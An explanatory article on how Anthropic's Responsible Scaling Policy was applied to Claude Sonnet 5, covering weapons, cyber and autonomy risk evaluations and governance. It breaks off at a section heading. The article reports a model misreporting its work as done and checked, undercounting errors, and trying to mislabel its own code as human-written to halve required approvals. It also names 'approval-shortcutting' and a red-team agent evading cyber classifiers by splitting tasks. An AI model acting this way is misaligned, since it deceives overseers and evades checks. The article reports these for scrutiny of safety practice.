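# Claude Sonnet 5 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: the risk determinations and the AI Safety Level question

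## How did Anthropic's policy work in June 2026, and who made the Sonnet 5 determination?

Claude Sonnet 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 30 June 2026 as the successor to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published a system card with the model, as it does for major new models, to report its tests and conclusions. In part of the card, Anthropic applies its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models.

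Until early 2026, Anthropic released models under an AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of safeguards. The summary, policy and cyber sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 give no ASL. Anthropic instead judged the model against four threat models, and described its safeguards against weapons misuse as equal to or stronger than its "historical ASL-3 protections".

Anthropic builds its models in classes, of which Sonnet is one of the cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) lists a price of $2 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word) and $10 per million output tokens. Opus models are generally more capable, and Mythos models are more capable still. Claude Mythos 5 was the strongest model Anthropic had assessed by June 2026, so it set what the company calls its capability frontier. Claude Fable 5 is the general-access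 configuration of Mythos 5.

Both models were unavailable during some of the Sonnet 5 testing because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive, so it left them out of a few of the newer tests. By 24 July, Fable 5 was the company's most capable general-access model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5. Despite the withdrawal, Anthropic continued to compare Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, and much of its reasoning about Sonnet 5 depends on that comparison.

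### From safety levels to threat models

Under the old policy, which ended with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic checked whether a model had reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability named in advance. If it had, Anthropic needed to meet the corresponding AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard, a set of technical and operational measures, before release. Anthropic could then name the standard that applied to a model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company deployed the model under the ASL-3 Standard.

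*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research group GovAI, points to a footnote that weakened the promise. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

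Williams and Freund report another motive that matters for reading the Sonnet 5 card. Under the old rule, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could require Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it.

A table has replaced the old rule. For each dangerous capability, it lists Anthropic's own plans and, separately, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company commits itself only to its own plans. For the industry, it mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, without specifying which controls would support that argument.

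Anthropic explains in an appendix that it still uses the term "ASL" for the safeguards it maintains for existing models. It stopped using the levels to specify what future models will need because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for that purpose. Claude Opus 4 became the first model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and in the new table Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving on those protections for models that could help with known weapons. Version 3 does not require anyone to assign a level to a new model, so the missing label on Sonnet 5 is not in itself a lapse.

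Version 3.3 of the policy was in force when Sonnet 5 came out. Anthropic revised version 3 four times in under five months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.1 from 2 April, 3.2 from 29 April and 3.3 from 26 May. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds the next revision, which took effect on 8 July, eight days after Sonnet 5's release. The difference matters because version 3.4 rewrote one of the four thresholds.

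### The four threat models

Anthropic uses "threat model" to mean a specific way an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe. Two of the four threat models concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern autonomous AI.

CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. At this threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards at ASL-3 strength or better.

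CB-2 covers new weapons. The danger is that a well-resourced team without one of the world's leading specialists could use a model in that person's place, from designing the agent to dispersing it. The notes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, a pool of perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19. The changelog for version 3.4 records no change to this threshold, and the threshold's wording closely matches the Sonnet 5 card.

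That definition was only five weeks old when Sonnet 5 came out. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.3, Anthropic reduced the level of harm required but changed the capability required from giving significant help to replacing a scarce expert, which looks harder for a model to meet. Anthropic said it made the revision to track the threat of concern better.

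Autonomy threat model 1 covers misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers did not intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to hide what they are doing. The concern is that a misaligned action could permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the most likely setting in the near term is an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Version 3.0 called this threat "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". Anthropic's own commitment is mostly to disclose its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

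Autonomy threat model 2 concerns AI that fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. The test it used in June dated from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and could be met in either of two ways. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second was that the rate of AI progress had doubled, compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and that automated research was a plausible main cause.

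Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, a year's scale-up would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive might fall well short of this, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

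The July revision, version 3.4, tightened the test by also requiring the pace to be double the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. Steady progress that would slow down without AI tools does not cross the threshold under this version, but under the June wording, whether it did was open to argument.

Cyberattacks are not among the four. Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. The Sonnet 5 card covers cyber capabilities in a separate chapter from the RSP.

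### What a system card has to do

Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In June 2026, each report had to cover all publicly available models, plus any internal model that posed significant extra risk. For every threat model, Anthropic must estimate the risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic (2026) said in the post announcing the rewrite that its aims included transparency and accountability in its decisions.

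A system card has a narrower scope, covering one new model and whether and how it changes the most recent risk assessment. The Sonnet 5 card is therefore hard to follow without the other documents it relies on. For weapons, Anthropic refers readers to its February 2026 Risk Report. For misaligned AI, it relies on a separate risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos-class model, and on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. For automated research, it relies on the system card for Mythos 5.

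The policy requires Anthropic to publish some risk analyses between Risk Reports. If the company determines that a model it has deployed internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. For a public release such as Sonnet 5, it must publish one if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than the models it has already analysed. Version 3.0 counted only the models in the latest Risk Report as already analysed. By June 2026, the policy counted all models whose relevant risks Anthropic had publicly analysed anywhere, including in system cards. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.3 revised this rule.

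Sonnet 5 did not meet the condition. Anthropic, which decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", found that Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier, and Mythos 5 already had a published analysis. This rule therefore did not require the risk analysis in the Sonnet 5 card, although Anthropic states the rule and the finding separately and does not explicitly draw that conclusion. The June wording exempted any model clearly weaker than Mythos 5. Under the version 3.0 wording, the question would have taken more work to answer, because Anthropic would have had to compare Sonnet 5 with the models in the latest Risk Report.

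### How the decision went

Anthropic says its process begins with capability evaluations. Its staff test several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and weigh the release candidates' results and the trend over training. For the weapons tests, they also used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score that any snapshot reached. Including the helpful-only version is a sensible precaution because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

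For a frontier model, Anthropic would normally add slower and more expensive evidence, such as uplift trials and expert red-teaming. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. Anthropic did neither in its weapons assessment of Sonnet 5 because it judged that the model does not push the frontier. It also did not run a new internal staff survey to assess automated research.

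Anthropic's subject-matter experts then write up their findings and analysis, and the company asks for internal feedback on them. Version 3.0 required feedback on a Risk Report to come from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic solicit comprehensive internal feedback. According to the changelog, the use of such feedback changed in version 3.1. The process described in the Sonnet 5 card matches the looser requirement.

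Finally, the material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO made the determination on Sonnet 5. Anthropic's account of the process identifies the officer only by title.

The RSO determines how the new model's capabilities and tendencies affect the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Under Anthropic's policy, the RSO also approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, so the same person has a say in both the assessment and the decisions that follow. Both the chief executive and the RSO must approve a full Risk Report. Anthropic writes that it "generally" follows the same procedure for updates such as the one on Sonnet 5, but it mentions only the RSO at the last step.

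The process also allows Anthropic to spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model may have crossed it and Anthropic already has safeguards that keep the risk low. For CB-1, for example, Anthropic treated Sonnet 5 as needing the protections without claiming to be certain that it had the capability.

### Who built the tests, and who checked the conclusion

Several outside organisations appear in the card as developers of tests, not as reviewers. Anthropic credits SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science with helping to develop two long tests on acquiring and designing a virus. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made a set of virology questions with images, and SecureBio made a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening at gene synthesis companies.

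Dyno Therapeutics, a partner on two tests of biological sequence design, also graded Sonnet 5's output on one of them, with the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

This work is useful and gives the scores some independence from Anthropic, but that independence doesn't extend to how the scores are interpreted. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and in its account of the RSP findings, no outside body endorses or disputes the conclusion that Sonnet 5 falls short of CB-2, or any other determination.

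The card contains an AI model's review of the alignment assessment, the chapter on whether Sonnet 5 behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the chapter and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion behind the chapter. It asked the instance to look for material misrepresentations and important omissions.

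The published review calls the chapter a fair summary and reports no material misrepresentation. It also lists two issues that staff had flagged internally and that the draft did not fully reflect: a pattern of "approval-shortcutting" when the model acts as an agent, and regressions in narrow categories of harm that were broader than the draft conveyed. According to the review, one passage was gentler in the public version than in the internal one.

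Anthropic discloses that this text is a revision, written after the model and a staff member briefly discussed what the chapter was meant to cover. The original version raised minor concerns about two regressions in handling suicidal users, which Anthropic considers outside the chapter's scope, and about too little discussion of leaks of confidential information. Anthropic also had to tell the model not to look up its earlier reviews of other cards, because it otherwise tended to produce nearly the same review.

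The exercise compares the public account with Anthropic staff's private discussions, so it can reveal where the public account is more favorable, and it evidently found a little of that. It can't detect a mistake that the staff share. It also covered only the alignment chapter, not the weapons findings or the RSO's determination.

### The board, the trust and outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy gives some role to people outside its management, including the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate oversight body. Nearly all of that role concerns Risk Reports. After the chief executive and the RSO approve a report, they send it to the board and the LTBT with their decision and the internal feedback. The board and the LTBT must themselves approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add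 little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic must commission an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They read a nearly unredacted version of the report and publish their comments.

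Version 3.2 of the policy, two months before Sonnet 5, gave the LTBT more power. According to Anthropic's summary, the LTBT can now request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult it about reviewers.

None of these powers applied to the Sonnet 5 card, because it was not a Risk Report and Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold. The regular briefings cover capability evaluations, so the LTBT may well have heard about Sonnet 5, but Anthropic mentions neither the trust nor the board in describing how it assessed the model. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

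Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public record. They still came round to a fairly positive view of version 3.0, mainly because they think the new reports make the company more transparent, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

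Anthropic writes in the policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for public review of this kind, that it is treating the practice as an experiment, and that it will work towards comprehensive external review. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations, for instance by committing to work with them. They wrote before version 3.2, which addressed part of the complaint by letting someone other than management call for a review.

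The case for not commissioning a full external review of Sonnet 5 is only partly convincing. It is reasonable to skip one for a model weaker than another already assessed, and requiring one for every mid-range release would probably use up the few qualified reviewers on the least dangerous models. But this reasoning depends on the assessment of Mythos 5. If Anthropic misjudged that model, the mistake carries over to the parts of the Sonnet 5 determination that rely on it, and nothing in the Sonnet 5 process would have brought in an outsider who could notice.

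## Was Sonnet 5 given an AI Safety Level, and what was decided about weapons risk?

Anthropic did not assign Sonnet 5 an AI Safety Level in the RSP chapter of the system card. The term "ASL" appears in that chapter only in the phrase "historical ASL-3 protections", which Anthropic uses to compare its current weapons safeguards with an older set.

Anthropic also publishes a short summary of each model on its Transparency Hub website. In the version dated 2 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) writes that it decided to deploy Sonnet 5 "under CB-1 capabilities and autonomy threat model 1", again without naming a level. The phrase is odd, since a model has capabilities rather than being deployed under them, and it looks like the old sentence with the level removed. In the same entry, Anthropic attributes the test summaries to its "Claude 4.8 system card", which is evidently a copying mistake, so the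 exact wording probably doesn't deserve much weight.

Anthropic comes closer to an answer in the Hub's entries for other models. It states that it deployed Opus 5, released in July, "with ASL-3 protections", and that Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Together, these statements strongly imply that Sonnet 5 also has ASL-3 protections, at least for weapons, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly. Sonnet 5 has no assigned level, but in practice it has the weapons protections that used to come with one.

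The label would not have told readers much. Anthropic says it also deployed the later Opus 5.5 with ASL-3 protections, but Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards in addition to the narrower set that Sonnet 5 has. The broader safeguards limit access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good.

Anthropic revised the Sonnet 5 system card in July, within two weeks of release. The main account of the revision is *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published policies. ConductAtlas found a new changelog listing a 10 July update to the results for BrowseComp, a test of how well AI agents search the web. The update added instructions for reproducing the result. ConductAtlas also counted 251 modified sentences, attributed many of the changes to formatting, and saw no apparent change to the safety findings.

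This last observation is weaker than it sounds, because ConductAtlas (2026) says on its comparison page that it captured both versions as PDFs and cannot compare their text. Nothing in the reported changelog indicates a change in the weapons findings, but ConductAtlas did not publish a line-by-line check that would rule one out.

### Known weapons

The CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic did not settle whether Sonnet 5 had crossed it, writing that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model does. But it treated Sonnet 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that Anthropic had already treated that way.

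On the Hub, Anthropic writes less guardedly that it thinks Sonnet 5 can significantly help such people produce known weapons. The decision is the same under either wording. It is also sensible given the doubt, because mistakenly blocking some harmless requests does far less harm than a model wrongly treated as safe could do by helping someone build a weapon.

Anthropic ran three automated evaluations for CB-1, one of which had two tasks. For each, it had set a benchmark of "notable capability" or a level of concern.

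| Test | Sonnet 5 | Benchmark | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.79 | above 0.80 | Opus 4.7: 0.82 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | above 0.80 | |
| Virology questions with images | 0.45 | 0.221 (expert average) | Opus 4.7: 0.50; Opus 4.8: 0.47; Mythos 5: 0.56 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 ("low concern") | |

Sonnet 5 met two of the four benchmarks and missed a third by a hundredth of a point. Anthropic attributes the lower score to answers less detailed than the marking scheme rewards, and also reports that an outside service restricted the model's access during part of the test. It concludes that the difference from Opus 4.7 is not meaningful for this threat. On the screening test, Anthropic is unsure whether small differences between models would matter in the real world. Overall, it considers Sonnet 5's CB-1 capabilities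 strong and the protections warranted.

The most immediate protection is a set of classifiers, automated filters that check exchanges in real time and block attempts to get help with these weapons. Some customers can get exemptions, and Anthropic controls who receives them. To find out whether the filters work, it pays outsiders who report ways past them (a bug bounty) and gathers intelligence on people who might misuse the model. Anthropic has several ways to respond quickly if someone finds a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards.

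The final protection is security around the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole them could run Sonnet 5 on their own computers without any of Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as "low but still not negligible" in the card's summary of findings, and as "very low but not negligible" in the conclusions to the weapons tests. It doesn't explain the difference, and both times it refers readers to its most recent Risk Report for the reasoning.

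The difference may just be careless editing, but Anthropic has treated the two terms as different elsewhere. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it announced that it had raised its estimate of another risk, that models behave in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low". For Sonnet 5's weapons risk, "low" is the safer reading because it is the higher estimate and Anthropic repeats it on the Hub.

### New weapons

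Anthropic determined that Sonnet 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To assess this, it ran two tests with Dyno Therapeutics that measure general skill at working out what a biological sequence does. Neither test involves anything dangerous, and the skill has many legitimate uses, including gene therapy.

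In the first test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that Dyno does not identify. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave each model a two-hour budget for using tools and ran it eight times.

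Anthropic set two benchmarks for a model's average score to exceed, one at the 75th percentile of the human participants and the other at the best human score. Prediction was scored by the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the sequences and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Sonnet 5 exceeded the first benchmark and also the 90th human percentile. On design, which Dyno scored by the best sequence proposed, Sonnet 5 fell below the 75th percentile and did about as well as Opus 4.7.

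Anthropic also ran a version in which each model had up to 24 hours and could learn from eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure and performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The human participants had no such help, so their scores can't be compared with the models' scores in this version.

The second test uses the adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, or capsid, and the model estimated how likely each was to assemble properly. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5.

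The benchmark was the score from a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model trained specifically on protein sequences. Sonnet 5 beat that score using only its own knowledge and reasoning. It also beat Sonnet 4.6 and both Opus models in the comparison, with several exceptions in the versions where the models had to train their own predictor from public data. Some of that data came from a different type of the virus and could be misleading. Every model except Mythos 5 did much worse when given this data, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 does not yet show good scientific judgement when data might be misleading. The test has no human baseline.

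### Ruling out CB-2 after a passed benchmark

Sonnet 5 therefore passed one of the two parts of the RNA test and the whole capsid benchmark, but Anthropic still ruled out CB-2. The results are consistent with that decision because Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient. Someone who could replace a leading weapons specialist would need to be good at this sort of prediction and at a great deal else.

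However, a test like this is mostly useful when a model fails it, because a clear failure is a reason to think the model lacks the dangerous capability, while a pass leaves the question open. Sonnet 5 did fail the design test, and Anthropic notes that the model does not match top performers in the US job market at design. Anthropic could have given this result more weight, but it never argues that falling below the 75th percentile on a task of a few hours is enough to rule out CB-2.

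Anthropic says Sonnet 5's capabilities are comparable to those of Opus 4.8, so it repeats the conclusion it reached for that model. The claim of comparable capabilities holds up reasonably well, since the results were mixed. Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8 slightly on the virology questions and did worse at RNA prediction, but it beat the Opus models on the main capsid measure.

The second half is harder to check because Anthropic restates the Opus 4.8 conclusion in the Sonnet 5 card without the evidence for it. Anthropic concluded that the model gives limited uplift to threat actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have the expertise.

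For automated AI research, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, which is clearly stronger, and if a stronger model falls short of a threshold, a weaker one should too. For weapons risk, Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8, which is only roughly equal to Sonnet 5 in this area. That comparison works if Opus 4.8 was well below the CB-2 threshold, but it is much less reassuring if Opus 4.8 was close, and Anthropic doesn't say in the Sonnet 5 card how far below it was.

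Later results suggest the conclusion was right. In one test that Anthropic reports on the Hub, models had to design proteins that met a list of requirements. Sonnet 5 scored 20.2%, about half of Mythos 5's 40.4%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0%. In October, Anthropic ranked Sonnet 5 below Haiku 5.5 at developing new biological weapons, and Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that none of these models met the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's argument is now better than the one it made in June, because if several stronger models don't meet the threshold, Sonnet 5 shouldn't either, although the argument still relies on Anthropic's own ranking.

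Anthropic's main stated doubt about Sonnet 5, concerning existing experts, appears in brackets but deserves more attention. The current CB-2 test largely excludes teams that already have an expert and use the model only to work faster. The doubt would have been much more central under the version 3.0 wording, which covered significant help to expert-backed teams, though only for a higher level of harm.

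### The tests Anthropic left out

Anthropic skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming for Sonnet 5, which is not its most capable model, so all the evidence in the weapons assessment comes from automated tests.

This makes little difference for CB-1. Human testing might have shown more precisely how much the model helps a beginner, but Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections.

For CB-2, the gap is more serious, because Anthropic was relying on the evidence to show that a threshold had not been crossed. Its later decisions show how useful human testing can be for this. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than its predecessors on the automated tests, and Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming to explain why it still fell short of the threshold. With Opus 5.5, the experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had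 relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. A multiple-choice test or a sequence-prediction score would be unlikely to reveal most of these weaknesses.

Anthropic had no findings of this kind for Sonnet 5. But a weaker model is unlikely to have impressed the experts more than Opus 5.5 did, so the omission probably did not lead to a wrong answer.

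There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Both thresholds cover chemical weapons, but all five tests in the weapons assessment are biological. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons and gives no separate reason for this. It says it monitors for chemical risks, as it has in the past, and blocks high-priority chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use. It also describes its findings as consistent with the card's broader life sciences results, which include a test of organic chemistry. That may be enough for CB-1, where Anthropic already assumes the worst case. For CB-2, the chemical weapons determination depends almost entirely on Sonnet 5's general similarity to Opus 4.8.

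### Cyber safeguards

Cyber misuse falls outside the RSP findings, but Anthropic still runs classifiers for it across all of Sonnet 5's traffic. By default, it blocks requests it considers malicious by definition, as well as especially dangerous ones that some people have legitimate reasons to make, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. It allows requests that are usually harmless, such as looking for flaws, and security professionals can apply for exemptions from the blocks. These safeguards are similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said at launch that they are less strict than Fable 5's. The capability results support the lighter safeguards. In 250 attempts against a version of the Firefox browser with safeguards off, Sonnet 5 never produced a full working exploit, while Mythos 5 did so 221 times. With the default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on this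 test and two others, but these scores do not show that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because nobody tried to get around them in the tests. Anthropic did test this on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, using an AI agent that could rewind the conversation and break a task into smaller steps when it was blocked. The agent completed most of its tasks against their default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5's.

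## Why did Anthropic conclude that Sonnet 5 did not raise the risks from autonomous AI?

Anthropic reached both its conclusions about autonomous AI mainly by comparing Sonnet 5 with stronger Claude models. It decided that Sonnet 5 does not cross the threshold for automated AI research because Claude Mythos 5, which is better at such research, does not cross it. On misalignment, it argued that Sonnet 5 adds nothing significant to the risk Anthropic had already described for its other models. The comparison works well for automated research but less well for misalignment.

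### The two grounds for the Mythos 5 finding

Anthropic gave two grounds for its finding in the Mythos 5 system card, published three weeks before Sonnet 5's release. The company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

The second reason mattered most. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 heavily in their daily work before its release, and the company collected examples of its mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. While monitoring one software release, Mythos 5 reported that everything was healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In another case, it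 tried to label its own code as a person's so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

These are bad mistakes, but human engineers also make bad mistakes, and Anthropic gives no comparable count for them. An error rate of about 5% for unverified guesses doesn't by itself show that a model can't replace a person. The finding therefore depends largely on the judgement of Anthropic's own staff, who know the work well but are not independent.

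Anthropic measured the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Claude Mythos Preview. Both models are above the trend line for earlier frontier models by a similar amount. Anthropic argues that if each model's gains were speeding up the development of the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line than Mythos Preview.

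That is a reasonable test, but only about two months separated the two models, a short time to look for a sustained change. Anthropic also measures internally how much AI speeds up its research. It says these measures show a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work, but well short of a doubling. It has published only some of them, for competitive reasons.

Anthropic got an outside opinion on Mythos 5 from METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR said it would need more time and more information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

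METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which the Sonnet 5 card refers back to. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. According to METR's updated review, most of the tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic had relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. The evidence on Mythos 5 is newer and broader, so this criticism weakens the Sonnet 5 decision less than it otherwise would.

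### The research tasks

Anthropic reported Sonnet 5's results on five automated tasks. The model had to speed up a kernel (a small program that does heavy computation), forecast a data series, speed up the training of a small language model, train a four-legged robot by trial and error, and write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run).

| Task | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Hours of human effort equivalent |
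|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speed-up | 284.52× | 371.75× | 430.93× | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Language model training, average speed-up | 26.49× | 50.67× | 69.61× | above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Four-legged robot, highest score | 19.94 | 24.73 | 29.55 | above 12 = 4 hours |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 76.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 90% = 40 hours |

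The last column converts scores into human working time. On the kernel task, making the program 200 times faster counts as eight hours of human work, and making it 300 times faster counts as 40 hours. Sonnet 5 made it 284.52 times faster, so its result counts as somewhere between eight and 40 hours. The hours don't rise in proportion to the speed-up, so these two points can't give a more exact figure. The conversion applies only to this task, so it doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 can do any job that takes a person eight hours.

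Anthropic writes in the caption to these results that all recent models pass the thresholds on all but one test. That is true of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which miss only the compiler threshold. Sonnet 5 missed both that threshold and the forecasting one, where its error was 5.80 and passing requires an error below 5.3. It also missed the 40-hour mark on the kernel task, though it passed the two lower marks. The same sentence appears under the results in the Mythos 5 card, so Anthropic probably copied it without checking it against Sonnet 5's results.

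The mistake makes Sonnet 5 look more capable than it was, so correcting it strengthens Anthropic's case. Anthropic designed these tests so that failing them would be evidence that a model could not meaningfully speed up AI research. They stopped being useful for that purpose once the strongest models passed nearly all of them. Sonnet 5's forecasting result is therefore some direct evidence that the model did not raise the risks from autonomous AI, though Anthropic didn't use it.

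However, a low score does not always mean low ability. When Anthropic re-ran the language model training task in June to fix a bug, Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of only 32.64×, well below the older Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Sonnet 5 may also have stopped early on this task, where it scored below even its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 trailed Mythos 5 on all five tasks, and stopping early is unlikely to explain all of that.

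Anthropic neither ran the staff survey nor calculated its capability index for Sonnet 5. An index score would have been a useful check that the model is weaker in general, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion. The finding about the pace of progress also applies to Sonnet 5, because if Mythos 5 had not doubled Anthropic's pace, a weaker model added three weeks later would not do so either.

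### What "very low" refers to

The threat model for misaligned AI applies to Sonnet 5, as it does to some earlier Claude models. This means Sonnet 5 has enough access and independence for its own misaligned actions to matter, not that Anthropic considers them likely. The company rated the risk "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

The rating comes from Anthropic's April 2026 Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any earlier Claude model, and people gave it more autonomy. Its skill at software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic had improved its monitoring and alignment testing, but it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk with Mythos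 Preview, but said this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic repeats its rating of very low risk and applies it to harm from misaligned actions by "our models", meaning all of them together. Anthropic separately claims that Sonnet 5 does not significantly increase the total risk. In the executive summary, however, Anthropic attributes the very low risk to Sonnet 5 itself and says that risk is higher than for previous Sonnet models.

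Anthropic doesn't argue for that last comparison in its risk assessment. It may be true, since Sonnet 5 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 also did better on most measures of alignment. The summary may be a loose paraphrase. Anthropic corrected the same part of the Mythos 5 card five days before Sonnet 5 came out, because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in the chapter.

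### The evidence on misalignment

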